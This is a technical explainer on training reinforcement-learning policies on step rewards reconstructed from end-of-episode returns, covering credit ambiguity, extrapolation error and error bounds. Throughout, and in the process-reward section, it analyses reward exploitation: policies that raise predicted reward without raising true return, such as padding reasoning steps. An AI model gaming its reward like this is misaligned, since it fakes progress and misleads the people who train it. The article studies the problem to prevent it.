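# How policies exploit reconstructed step rewards outside the data the reward model was fitted on

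## What is a reconstructed reward, and how is a policy trained on it?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to improve its behaviour as measured by a numerical score. At each step of a task, the program is in a *state* s (for example, the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, or the text a language model has written so far) and takes an *action* a. The *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* τ is one run from a starting state to the end, and its *return* R(τ) is its total true reward. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

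Textbook accounts assume a reward after every step, but many real tasks give only one score, at the end of the episode. A chemist can measure the property of a designed molecule only after the last modification. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, give the example of a self-driving car, where a person can grade a whole drive but would probably refuse to grade every moment of it. One solution is to fit a model that splits the final score into a *reconstructed reward* for each step, written r̂(s,a), and then train the policy on these rewards. However, the policy can learn to raise the predicted total without raising the actual return, especially in situations missing from the data used to fit r̂.

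### Why one score at the end makes learning slow

Most algorithms learn by estimating how much reward will follow each action, and there are two standard ways to do it. Temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next, so information about a final reward moves back one step at a time. *Blog post to RUDDER*, which explains a method described below, shows that each step back multiplies this signal by the learning rate and the discount factor. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, one backward pass over ten steps leaves a ten-billionth of the signal. Monte Carlo learning avoids this by averaging the returns of complete episodes, but then every action gets credit or blame for everything else that happened in the episode, and the averages take a great many episodes to stabilize.

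In *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) trained simulated walking robots but withheld the reward for k−1 steps and gave the accumulated sum at step k. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, did progressively worse as k grew, and it learned no useful behaviour when the whole sum came at the end of the episode.

A policy can also be trained without step rewards. Policy-gradient methods can weight every action in an episode by the episode's return, and evolutionary methods compare whole policies by their returns alone. Neither uses r̂, so the policy cannot exploit faults in it. But these methods need more data. Efroni and colleagues note that where exploration is hard, the number of episodes a plain policy gradient needs can grow exponentially with episode length.

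### The sum assumption and the least-squares loss

Splitting a return into step rewards makes sense if the return was a sum to begin with. The usual assumption is that there exists a *true step reward* r*(s,a), which nobody observes, such that

R(τ) = Σₜ r*(sₜ,aₜ).

Distance run, time spent navigating and number of products made all fit this additive form, but not all scores do. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) study a learner that gets only a verdict of "good" or "bad" on the whole episode. Such a verdict need not be additive. For example, if one collision is enough to fail a drive, a second does not change the verdict. In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) treat the sum only as an approximation. They point out that without such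 structure, a learner might in the worst case have to try every possible episode to recover the score.

Given the assumption, *return decomposition* means fitting a model whose step rewards add up to the observed return of each episode. The standard loss is the expected squared error of the total:

L(r̂) = E[(R(τ) − Σₜ r̂(sₜ,aₜ))²], with τ drawn from the stored episodes D.

The quantity inside the square is the *return residual* of the episode. The loss contains only totals, not individual step rewards. The *training distribution* consists of the states, actions and whole episodes in D.

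In a small task with finitely many states and actions, fitting the step rewards is ordinary linear regression. Efroni and colleagues turn each episode into a row of counts of how often each state-action pair occurred. The return is this row times the unknown rewards, plus noise, so regularised least squares gives r̂ in closed form. They also prove that r̂ concentrates around the true rewards, but they measure the error in a norm weighted by the collected counts. The guarantee is therefore tight for combinations of steps that occurred often in the episodes and very loose for those that hardly occurred.

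### Three ways of assigning step rewards

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2019), which gave return decomposition its name, does not minimise this loss directly. It trains an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory along a sequence, to predict the return of the whole episode at every time step. Each step's reward is the change in the prediction since the previous step. *Blog post to RUDDER* illustrates the idea with an agent that must fetch a key, open a door and take a treasure. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an episode starts with a 10% chance of success, which rises to 40% with the key in hand and to 80% once the door is open. In a successful episode, the reward is 0.3 for the key, 0.4 for the door and 0.2 for the treasure, with the initial 0.1 going to the first step. These rewards add up to the last prediction, here 1. If the last prediction differs from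 the true return, RUDDER adds the difference as an extra reward after the final step to make the totals match.

Those rewards are not estimates of r*, which in the treasure room is 1 for taking the treasure and 0 for everything else. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that RUDDER's ideal reward is the difference between two successive *action values*. The action value q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The ideal reward therefore depends on the previous step as well as the current one, and also on the policy, so the key is worth more under a better policy.

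Gangwani and colleagues propose a much simpler method, Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR), which needs no reward network. The reward for a state-action pair is the average return of all past episodes that contain it, rescaled so that the worst return seen is 0 and the best is 1. In the invented treasure room, a step that occurs in every episode gets a reward of 0.1, picking up the key gets 0.4, and opening the door gets 0.8. These rewards are levels of expected return, whereas RUDDER's rewards are the changes in expected return from one step to the next. IRCR's rewards do not add up to the return, so it is a return decomposition only in a loose sense. When states are continuous, hardly any pair occurs twice, so each stored step gets the rescaled return of its own episode, and the averaging happens in the network that estimates future reward.

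Randomized return decomposition (RRD), from Ren and colleagues, goes back to the least-squares loss and approximates it with less computation. The full loss requires the model to evaluate every step of an episode for a single return label, and episodes in their simulated robot tasks run for up to 1,000 steps. RRD instead draws a random subset of K steps (64 by default), adds up their predicted rewards and multiplies by T/K, where T is the length of the episode. On average, this scaled sum equals the sum of predicted rewards over the whole episode, but squaring its error adds a penalty that grows with how much those rewards vary within the episode. Setting K = T gives plain least squares, while with K = 1, episodes of equal length and a sufficiently flexible model, the best fit is IRCR's average return divided by T. In their own comparison on these robots, with 30 runs per curve, RRD generally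 learned faster than IRCR and RUDDER and ended with better policies.

### The training loop

RRD's procedure is a good model for the whole family:

1. Run the current policy for one episode and record the states, the actions and the final return.
2. Add the episode to a buffer of past episodes.
3. Draw a few stored episodes (four, in the robot experiments), pick a random subset of steps from each, and adjust the reward model to shrink the loss. Repeat many times.
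4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that takes r̂(s,a) where the step reward would normally go. Then return to step 1.

In step 4 Ren and colleagues use soft actor-critic, which trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic learns from stored transitions. For each one, r̂ supplies the reward for the step taken, and the critic estimates the reward that follows, using an action the current policy would choose. That action may not appear in the stored data, so the critic, like r̂, may have to extrapolate. An error in r̂ at one step also affects the critic's estimates for the steps that lead to it. Even if r̂ had no errors, there would be a small mismatch, because the reward model fits undiscounted totals while the policy maximises a discounted sum. At their discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37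 of its value.

Because step 1 collects each episode with the latest policy, each policy update changes the data for the next reward update. The data change slowly in RRD, whose buffer holds a million steps, or a thousand full-length episodes. Once it is full, the newest episode makes up a thousandth of what the reward model learns from. RUDDER's buffer instead favours episodes whose return the LSTM predicted badly. The frequency of reward updates also varies, and the version of RUDDER in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) updates the LSTM once every 25 episodes. The loop itself has hardly changed. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write code that condenses each state and action into a few task-related factors, but it fits the rewards with the same squared error on the total and alternates the same updates.

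Gangwani and colleagues reject the alternative of fitting r̂ once, on data from an exploratory policy, and then keeping it fixed, because no exploratory policy is likely to visit enough of a high-dimensional space. They add that r̂ usually doesn't need to be accurate everywhere. For example, if the goal is always to the right of the start, rewards in the left half of the grid can be imprecise as long as something discourages the agent from going left.

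That proviso matters because a neural reward model can violate it. The tabular version of IRCR satisfies it almost by accident, since it gives a reward of 0, the lowest possible, to any state-action pair that no episode has visited. A neural model outputs some number for every pair, and the loss does nothing to keep that number low for pairs unlike anything in the buffer. Gangwani and colleagues use an analogy to suggest that the loop improves the policy at all. Their rewards correlate with the returns, so increasing one should tend to increase the other, but they leave the theory to future work.

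### Process reward models: a value or a share?

Language models that solve problems in many steps have the same difficulty, since often the only reliable signal is whether the final answer is right. A *process reward model* scores the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning or actions. People can label the steps by hand, but deriving the labels from outcomes is cheaper and now common. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a method in which a language model finishes a partial solution many times, and the last step of that partial solution is labeled with the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) compares this "soft" label with a "hard" one, which is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise.

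A success fraction estimates the chance of eventually getting the answer right, so it is a *value*, a forecast of the return from this point on, rather than an additive share of the return. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) says that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas a value model estimates the potential to succeed later, and that training a process reward model on sampled completions mixes value estimation into that judgment. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) deliberately use the value for agents that browse or shop online, because they consider a click to have no clear-cut correctness (an agent can undo a wrong one with the back button). They fit the expected success after each action, which they call promise, and add a term for progress, the difference between successive values.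 Progress is very nearly RUDDER's reward, and *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's differences directly to segments of a language model's reasoning.

The distinction matters once a policy trains on the scores. Take a correct four-step solution whose chance of success after each step is 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. Its return is 1. The values sum to 2.9, and adding ten more steps at 0.9 would raise the sum to 11.9, so a policy rewarded with the sum of values can increase its reward just by padding its solutions. The differences (0.5, 0, 0.4 and 0.1) sum to 1 however long the solution is. Unlike r*, values can also go out of date. They describe the chances of success for the model that finished the solutions, so when that model improves, the old labels are wrong even for steps that have not changed.

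### The problem, stated exactly

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy and Ĵ(π) for its expected total of reconstructed rewards. Let d_π(s,a) be the expected number of times per episode that π takes action a in state s. A policy's expected return is its visit counts times the step rewards, an identity that Efroni and colleagues build on, so under the sum assumption

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = Σ d_π(s,a) · (r̂(s,a) − r*(s,a)),

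where the sum runs over all states and actions. Fitting makes the residuals small on stored episodes, which came from earlier policies. The policy update then looks for a π with a high Ĵ(π), and it is free to shift d_π towards pairs that those episodes seldom or never contained. *Coverage* describes how far it has moved: how often the data contain what π does, measured as a ratio of visit frequencies. *Reward exploitation* is a rise in Ĵ during training that J does not match. Where the step scores are values, their total is not on the scale of the return and the subtraction means little, but the symptom is the same, a predicted reward that keeps climbing while the true return stalls or falls.

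We need to explain how large the gap Ĵ(π) − J(π) can become when the policy is chosen by searching for a high Ĵ, and which changes to the fitting, the updating or the reward keep it small. Every new episode ends with its true return, so the learner can estimate the gap directly by averaging the return residual over fresh episodes and reversing its sign. But this estimate is available only after the policy has changed, and one number per episode does not identify which steps caused the error.

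## Why can a model that predicts returns perfectly misjudge single steps?

Each episode gives the learner one equation, in which the step rewards add up to the observed return. An episode of 1,000 steps can contain 1,000 unknowns, so the unknowns usually far outnumber the equations. Ren and colleagues call return decomposition ill-posed for this reason, and warn that some solutions can minimise the squared error on the totals but do little to guide a policy. *Credit ambiguity* means that many step-reward assignments fit all observed returns equally well.

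### Errors that cancel in every observed return

Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that every episode has 12 steps, each of type A, B or C. The true reward is 3 for an A step and 0 for a B or C step. Every episode in the data contains four steps of each type, so every return is 12. If a, b and c are the estimated rewards for the three types, then all the episodes, however many there are, give the same equation, 4a + 4b + 4c = 12, or a + b + c = 3.

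Any three numbers that add up to 3 therefore fit the returns perfectly. For example, (0.3, 1.5, 1.2) undervalues A by 2.7 and overvalues B by 1.5 and C by 1.2. Since the types occur equally often, these errors cancel and the return residual is 0 in every episode. The usual test on held-out episodes doesn't reveal the errors either, because those episodes have the same mix of steps.

The assignment the model learns depends on its starting values. Gradient descent on the squared error moves each estimate in proportion to how often its type occurred, so here it moves all three by the same amount. From (0, 0, 0) it ends at (1, 1, 1). From (−0.7, 0.5, 0.2), arbitrary values that a model might have before training, it ends at (0.3, 1.5, 1.2). The second result ranks B highest and A lowest entirely because of the starting values.

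The errors show up once the mix changes:

| Rewards for A, B, C | Total for 4 A, 4 B, 4 C (all the data) | Total for 3 A, 5 B, 4 C | Total for 5 A, 4 B, 3 C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 (true) | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.3, 1.5, 1.2 | 12 | 13.2 | 11.1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Replacing a single A step with a B step lowers the true return by 3 and raises the predicted one by 1.2.

The error in a policy's predicted return, Ĵ(π) − J(π), is the sum of each step's reward error multiplied by the average number of times the policy takes that step. If the model predicts the return of every stored episode perfectly, this sum is zero for each episode's step counts. It is then also zero for any policy whose average counts are a weighted combination of the stored ones, even if the individual step rewards are wrong. For any other policy, some assignment of step rewards fits the data perfectly but gives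 the wrong return.

Checking how well the data cover single steps does not reveal this problem. A policy that produces 3 A, 5 B and 4 C takes no type of step more than 1.25 times as often as the data do, so coverage looks excellent. The guarantee of Efroni and colleagues does reflect the problem, because it weights errors by the counts in whole episodes. The weight on the error in exchanging an A for a B stays at the small constant they add for regularisation, however many episodes are collected, so the bound on that error never tightens.

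Some errors on single steps are harmless. If the rules of a task make every episode begin with step X and end with step Y, then without discounting, moving two points of reward from X to Y leaves the total for every possible episode unchanged. RUDDER relies on this kind of freedom to move reward between steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that even a poor redistribution leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as long as the redistributed rewards still add up to the return. The harmful errors are those that cancel in the observed episodes but not in others.

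### Why steps occur together

The example is artificial because the return never varies, but variation alone does not solve the problem. Suppose the number of A steps varies between episodes but always equals the number of B steps. The returns now vary too, and we can infer from them that C is worth 0. For A and B, we can infer only that a + b = 3, and least squares starting from zero assigns 1.5 to each.

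Learned behaviour easily produces such pairings, because the episodes come from a few similar policies with the same habits. Qu and colleagues describe a toy case in which an agent has to find a hidden button that opens a door, but early in training it more easily finds a nearby light switch. Many of its successful episodes therefore contain both "light on" and "door opened". A model fitted to the returns then tends to reward the light, and the policy can get stuck attending to it. They did not run this as an experiment, but the mechanism is the same as for the A and B steps above. A model fitted to returns cannot separate the light from the door until some episodes contain one without the other.

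Models that read the whole history of an episode have a related weakness, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call the explaining-away problem. The network predicts the return from later states and misses the earlier actions that caused it. In the treasure room, the last state may show the treasure in the agent's hands. If the network predicts the return from that state alone, it gives no credit to the key, which the agent needed to get the treasure.

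Inferring single values from totals is also an old problem outside reinforcement learning. *Learning from Aggregate Observations* (2020) points to ecological inference, where researchers try to infer individual behavior from group data.

### Steps the model has never seen

Extrapolation is a separate source of error. Suppose a new policy takes a step of type D, which no stored episode contains. A table of rewards would leave D at its initial value, while a neural network would compute a value from any features D shares with A, B and C.

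Credit ambiguity and extrapolation error can occur separately. If the true reward of every stored step were known, the model could fit A, B and C individually and credit ambiguity would disappear, but the value of D would still be a guess. Credit ambiguity can also exist without any extrapolation, as in a table where every entry has occurred a million times. A detector for unfamiliar inputs would flag the D step but not the extra B step, since B is as familiar as anything in the data.

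In a neural reward model, the two faults combine. If D resembles B, the network is likely to inflate D's value too. Shared features can also help, because they force similar steps to have similar rewards, which leaves fewer values for the returns to determine. Whether they help depends on whether the similarity the network picks up is related to reward.

### What RRD's variance penalty does

RRD narrows the choice among well-fitting assignments by penalising rewards that vary within an episode. Ren and colleagues derive the penalty from their sampling scheme. Take one episode with return R, and let G be the sum of its predicted rewards. RRD replaces G with G_K, the sum over K random steps scaled up by T/K. The error splits into two parts:

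R − G_K = (R − G) + (G − G_K).

Square this and average over the random choice of steps. The cross term vanishes, because G_K equals G on average. What remains is (R − G)², the ordinary squared error, plus the variance of G_K. The standard formula for sampling without replacement gives that variance, so

L_RRD = L + E[ T² · V(τ) · (1/K) · (T − K)/(T − 1) ],

where L is the least-squares loss and V(τ) is the variance of the predicted rewards across the steps of episode τ. The penalty shrinks as K grows. With K = 64 and episodes of 1,000 steps it comes to about 14,600 · V(τ). Step rewards with a standard deviation of 1 within an episode then cost as much as missing its return by 121.

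In the A, B, C data, V is 2 for the true rewards (3, 0, 0), 0.26 for (0.3, 1.5, 1.2) and 0 for (1, 1, 1). With K = 4, the penalties are about 52, 7 and 0. All three assignments have zero error on the totals, so their losses differ only in the penalty, and the true rewards have the highest loss. RRD therefore ends at (1, 1, 1) from any starting point.

Smoothness thus stops random starting values from deciding which type looks best, and it prevents large errors of opposite sign from persisting because they cancel. In episodes of fixed length, a policy cannot raise its predicted reward by swapping A steps for B steps, or by taking more A steps. The model therefore no longer misleads the policy about the three types, but it gives no useful guidance either. If episodes can vary in length, every extra step adds 1 to the prediction whether or not it achieves anything. The penalty is an average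 over stored episodes, so it does not directly limit the reward for a D step.

The penalty also distorts step rewards that the data do determine, because it pulls real differences between them towards zero. Ren and colleagues varied K from 1 to 128 and found that fairly large values, meaning weaker penalties, generally gave better policies. Raising K above the default of 64 clearly helped only in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose episodes never end early. *Learning from Aggregate responses* (2024) studies a similar trade-off outside reinforcement learning. It compares a loss on groups with a loss on their individual members and proposes an estimator that interpolates between the two.

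### Did the penalty help in practice?

To isolate the effect of the penalty, Ren and colleagues trained a second version of RRD that estimates the variance term from the same random steps and subtracts it from the loss. This version minimises the plain least-squares loss without evaluating whole episodes. They compared the two versions on the same simulated robots as before (the MuJoCo benchmark), again with 30 runs per curve. In most tasks, the version with the penalty learned faster and ended with a better policy.

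The curves show true return but not predicted return, so we can't use them to determine whether the unpenalised version did worse because its policies exploited errors in r̂. Noisy training, or a reward that gave too little guidance, would produce the same curves. Ren and colleagues name two possible benefits of the penalty, a smaller set of solutions and less noisy gradient estimates, and the comparison does not separate them. Subtracting an estimated variance may also add noise, which would hurt the unpenalised version for reasons unrelated to credit assignment.

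They looked at individual step rewards in one other place. They drew 1,000 samples from the first million training steps and plotted the predicted reward against the distance the robot moved forward in that step. The two correlated strongly, which is good evidence that return decomposition can find the right steps in these tasks, where moving forward is most of the reward and a learning robot's speed probably varies enough for the model to detect this. But the samples came from the same training run that supplied the reward model's data, so the plot does not show how the model scores steps from a policy it has not yet been fitted on.

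### Restricting what the reward may depend on

Smoothness does not determine which features of a step matter. Another way to reduce ambiguity is to give r̂ only some of those features. *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents Generative Return Decomposition (GRD), which learns an on/off switch for every dimension of the state and the action. The switch determines whether that dimension can affect the reward. GRD learns similar switches for how states and actions affect the next state. The reward model still minimises the squared error on the return, and an extra term pushes the switches towards "off". The policy then receives only the state dimensions that affect the reward directly or through the next state.

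Zhang and colleagues also claim to prove that the true step rewards are identifiable, meaning that the observed returns determine them. The A, B, C example seems to contradict this. They write the return as a weighted sum of features, add a weight-decay term (a penalty on large weights) and derive a formula with a single solution. But weight decay produces a single solution even when infinitely many solutions fit the returns. Applied to the A, B, C data, the same formula gives almost exactly (1, 1, 1). The theorem does assume *faithfulness*, roughly that real influences never cancel out in the data, and the example violates this because its returns never vary. But the part of the proof about the reward weights doesn't use that assumption. Faithfulness also depends on the policies that collected the data, and it may not hold if a policy has fixed habits.

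The preference for few switches doesn't identify the true rewards in the example either. A constant reward of 1 fits every return with all the switches off, which gives (1, 1, 1) again. The preference is more useful when a state has many irrelevant dimensions and the returns vary enough to show which ones they are. On eight MuJoCo tasks, with five runs each, GRD learned faster than IRCR and both versions of RRD and reached higher returns. But it can also switch off too much. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the average return after a million steps was 159 without the penalty on state-to-reward switches, 262 with a moderate penalty, and 158 with one ten times stronger, which left only 17% of the state dimensions able to affect the reward. The runs varied widely, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

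Latent Reward, the method of Qu and colleagues, restricts the reward model to the few factors that a language model's code computes. They give GPT-4o descriptions of the task and each state dimension. GPT-4o writes five candidate programs and merges them into one. The system then tests the program on random states and returns any error messages to GPT-4o until the code works. For a humanoid robot that has to stand up, the code reduces 376 state dimensions to about six factors, such as the torso's height, its stability and the size of the torques.

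Their theory gives a tighter error bound because there are fewer values to estimate, assuming that the true reward depends only on the chosen factors. Having fewer unknowns helps only if it removes the right ambiguity. Code that treated B and C as the same would leave the equation 4a + 8b = 12, which (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.5) all satisfy. Code that counted only A steps would leave a single solution, but then the language model would have chosen which steps earn reward, and the returns would have determined only how much. Code that counted only B steps would have fit the returns just as perfectly.

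The factors seem well chosen in practice. Qu and colleagues measured the absolute difference between predicted and true step rewards, a rare direct test of values that the returns don't determine. On HalfCheetah the average error was 0.7 for Latent Reward, 9.6 for plain least squares and 10.7 for RRD without its variance penalty. For scale, the best HalfCheetah policies trained with GRD earned about 15 per step, so the errors of the two unrestricted models are of the same order as the reward itself. The comparison leaves out RRD with its penalty, so it doesn't show whether smoothness reduces errors on single steps.

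However, a reward's usefulness for training depends on more than how small its error is. In some tasks, policies trained with Latent Reward did better than policies trained on the true step rewards. Qu and colleagues attribute this to factors such as stability, which help the robot learn but are missing from the true reward.

Neither group reports testing its reward model on data shifted away from the training distribution. The closest is GRD's experiment on Ant, a four-legged robot whose state has 111 dimensions, most of them unused. Zhang and colleagues added noise to the unused dimensions while evaluating the finished policies. GRD's policy was unaffected, while the others got worse. This experiment tests how well the policies handle noisy inputs, but it doesn't test the reward model, which isn't used after training.

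Qu and colleagues made sure that GPT-4o had not just memorised the benchmarks by inventing a task in which three agents spread out to form the largest possible triangle. Latent Reward did well there too, but the task was new only to the language model, since the reward network trained on it as usual. In both studies the reward model kept learning from fresh episodes as the policy changed, so good final returns could reflect better credit for single steps, timely correction of bad credit, or both.

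## How does an improving policy find the errors, and how much can it lose?

Suppose r̂ stays fixed while the policy trains on it. It overestimates the return of some policies and underestimates the return of others. Training selects for high predicted return, so it tends to select overestimated policies, even if the errors are negative as often as positive.

For example, suppose a learner compares 1,001 policies (the numbers are invented). One has a true return of 12 and the others have 10, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate among the 1,000 poorer policies is then about 13.2 on average, and the best policy gets the highest estimate overall only about one time in eight. The learner therefore usually picks a policy with a true return of 10 and expects it to return more than 13.

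Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) analyse this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. They study learning from a fixed dataset in which the step rewards are visible, but their central theorem applies to any estimated score. They argue that real tasks are likely to come close to the worst case, because good policies are rare and the data leave the value of most policies uncertain. With so many poor policies, some will have estimated scores far above their true values.

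Similar policies share many steps and therefore many errors, so a thousand of them offer fewer independent chances of a lucky error than the example assumes. But gradient training does not depend on luck, because it follows the slope of Ĵ, which is the slope of the true return J plus the slope of the error Ĵ − J. An update that adds a point to the error raises Ĵ by the same amount as one that adds a point to the true return. Once the easy improvements in J run out, most of the remaining slope may come from the error.

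### Splitting the loss into two errors

Write e(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − r*(s,a) for the error on one step, so that the gap between predicted and true return becomes

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = E[Σₜ e(sₜ,aₜ)], with episodes from π.

Let π* be the policy with the highest true return and π̂ the one with the highest predicted return. Adding and subtracting their predicted returns gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

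The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest predicted return. The loss is therefore at most the underestimate of the best policy's return plus the overestimate of π̂'s return.

In the A, B, C example, the estimates (0.3, 1.5, 1.2) fitted every observed return perfectly, although the true rewards were (3, 0, 0). Suppose the policy can freely choose the type of each of its 12 steps:

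| Steps of type A, B, C | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 (the data) | 12 | 12 |
| 0, 8, 4 | 16.8 | 0 |
| 0, 12, 0 (highest predicted return) | 18 | 0 |
| 12, 0, 0 (best policy) | 3.6 | 36 |

Replacing an A step with a B step raises the return predicted by r̂ more than any other single change, but four such replacements eliminate all of the true return. Replacing the C steps with B steps as well raises the predicted return by another 1.2, so the policy ends up choosing B at every step.

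The best policy takes only A steps, so the loss is 36. The bound adds the 32.4 underestimate of the all-A return to the 18 overestimate of the all-B return, which gives 50.4. This exceeds the actual loss by 14.4, which is the difference between the two predicted returns.

Buckman and colleagues prove a sharper bound with two parts. The first part replaces the best policy's underestimate with the smallest sum, over all policies, of a policy's shortfall from the best policy and its underestimate. The second part is still the largest overestimate of any policy. Here the sum is smallest for the policy that is all B, whose shortfall of 36 and underestimate of −18 add up to 18. Adding the largest overestimate, also 18, gives exactly 36. The two kinds of error matter unequally, because one good policy with a fair estimate is enough to make the first part small, while the second part is small only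 if no policy has a large overestimate.

The smooth assignment (1, 1, 1) predicts 12 for every policy, so a policy that starts with four steps of each type stays 24 below the best one. That loss comes entirely from underestimating the policy that takes only A steps. Underestimates can therefore make the learner miss an improvement, but a policy ends up worse than it started only if the model overestimates the new behaviour relative to the old.

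### A small training error can hide a large loss

To connect the loss with the fit of the reward model, write e(τ) for the sum of the step errors in episode τ. If returns contain no noise, this is the return residual with its sign reversed, and the least-squares loss L(r̂) is the average of e(τ)² over the distribution that produced the data. Define the *whole-episode coverage ratio* C_ep(π) as the largest value, over all episodes, of the episode's probability under π divided by its probability in the data. Then

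(Ĵ(π) − J(π))² = (E_π[e(τ)])² ≤ E_π[e(τ)²] ≤ C_ep(π) · L(r̂).

The first inequality follows from Cauchy-Schwarz. The second holds because no episode is more than C_ep(π) times as likely under π as in the data. Taking square roots shows that the error in the policy's predicted return is at most √C_ep(π) times the root-mean-square training error.

The bound can be exact. Suppose one training episode in 10,000 is of a reckless kind that returns 3, but the model predicts 13. The model predicts all other episodes correctly, and the best policy returns 12. The mean squared error is 10² / 10,000 = 0.01, so the root-mean-square error is 0.1. A policy that produces only reckless episodes has a coverage ratio of 10,000, so the bound on its error is √10,000 × 0.1 = 10, which equals the overestimate. A learner that maximizes predicted return chooses this policy and loses 9 relative to the best policy.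 A test set of 1,000 held-out episodes has less than a 10% chance of containing a reckless episode.

For a fixed data distribution that covers every policy to some degree, a small enough training error guarantees a small loss. But no training error above zero guarantees this for every data distribution, because the same training error can allow a larger overestimate when reckless episodes are rarer.

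A guarantee on the loss has to account for both the best policy and the chosen one. Nobody knows in advance which policy training will choose, so without added caution the data must cover every policy it might choose.

### Whole episodes and single steps

Requiring coverage of whole episodes is very demanding. Suppose a task has 20 steps, with one state per step and two actions, and the data come from a policy that picks each action with probability ½. If a new policy always takes the first action, its only episode has probability 1 under the new policy and 2⁻²⁰ in the data, so C_ep = 2²⁰, or about a million. The *step-level coverage ratio*, C_step, compares how often a given state and action occur at a given step under the new policy and in the data. In this example, it is 1/½ = 2.

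The step-level ratio is never larger than the whole-episode ratio, and the difference can grow exponentially with episode length. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) shows that for any C ≥ 1 and any episode length T, there are tasks where the step-level ratio is C and the whole-episode ratio is C^T.

If the learner could see every step reward, step-level coverage would usually be enough, because small errors on individual steps stay small when those steps become twice as frequent. When the learner fits only totals, errors on different steps can cancel, so we might expect to need the whole-episode ratio. In the 20-step task, that ratio allows an error √(2²⁰) = 1,024 times the typical training error.

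The true worst case in this task is much milder. At each step, let the errors on the two actions be m + δ and m − δ, where m and δ can differ between steps, and let M be the sum of the m's. Because the data policy chooses its actions independently, the δ's do not cancel on average. They appear as variation in the return residuals, whose mean square is M² + Σδ². The worst policy takes the overestimated action at every step, for a total error of M + Σ|δ|. By Cauchy-Schwarz, this is at most √21 (about 4.6) times the typical training error.

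### When step-level coverage suffices

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general result of this kind. They fit step rewards to returns by least squares, as in return decomposition. They assume that the return is a sum of step rewards, that the true step reward is among the candidate models, and that all episodes come independently from one data-collecting policy that chooses its action from the current state alone. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and n episodes of T steps, the error in the predicted return of any policy π is at most of the order of

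T^(3/2) · √(C_step(π)/n),

apart from a logarithmic term that depends on the number of candidate models. The whole-episode ratio does not appear.

The proof relies on the *Markov property*, which means that, given the current state, what happens next does not depend on how the episode got there. Suppose the errors add up to nearly zero in almost every training episode, and many episodes pass through the same intermediate state. If the sum of the errors after this state varied between episodes, the sum before it would have to vary by the opposite amount to keep the total near zero. This cannot happen, because the two sums are independent given the state. So the sum of the errors up to that state must be nearly the same every time.

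Each well-covered state therefore has a fixed accumulated error, and the error on a step between two such states is the difference between their accumulated errors. These differences cancel along any route through well-covered states, even one that no training episode followed in full. The remaining credit ambiguity is harmless because it moves reward between steps without changing the total. States where this fails are rare in the data, and a new policy can visit them at most C_step times as often as the data does.

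The theorem describes how the error grows, but it does not guarantee a small loss in any particular task. The proof of the underlying lemma bounds the mean squared error under the new policy by 7,425 · T³ · C_step times the mean squared error in the data. In the two-action task, this guarantee is weaker than the one from the whole-episode ratio at 20 steps, but stronger from 29 steps on. For a 1,000-step task with a step-level ratio of 2, the square root of T³ · C_step is about 45,000, even without the constant. That is far smaller than √2¹⁰⁰⁰, but still too large to give much assurance about deploying the policy.

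*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) later narrowed the range. Ren and Xie let step rewards lie between 0 and 1, so returns can reach T. They prove that a cautious algorithm loses at most about T²√(C_step(π*)/n), and the data only needs to cover the best policy. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Their hard example resembles the 20-step task, with one state per step, two actions and a coverage ratio of at most 2. Even with such good coverage, getting within ε of the best policy can take on the order of T⁴/ε² episodes when each episode has only one score, about T times the T³/ε² needed when every step reward is visible.

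### Why the A, B, C example escapes the theorem

If the order of the steps is random, the all-B policy takes B at most three times as often as B occurs in the data at any point in the episode. Its predicted return is too high by 18, even though the theorem would seem to guarantee a prediction close to the true return, since the policy's step-level ratio is 3 and the training error is 0.

No policy that chooses each step from the state alone could have produced these data. Every episode contains exactly four steps of each type, so after four A steps the next step must be B or C. The choice therefore depends on the history, but the state records only the position in the episode. This dependence lets earlier steps compensate for later ones, which the Markov property would have ruled out.

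If a policy instead picked each type independently with probability ⅓, the counts would vary between episodes. The estimates (0.3, 1.5, 1.2) would then mispredict returns by 6.6 on a typical episode. Even always predicting 12 would do better, with a typical error of 4.9. With enough of these episodes, least squares would recover (3, 0, 0).

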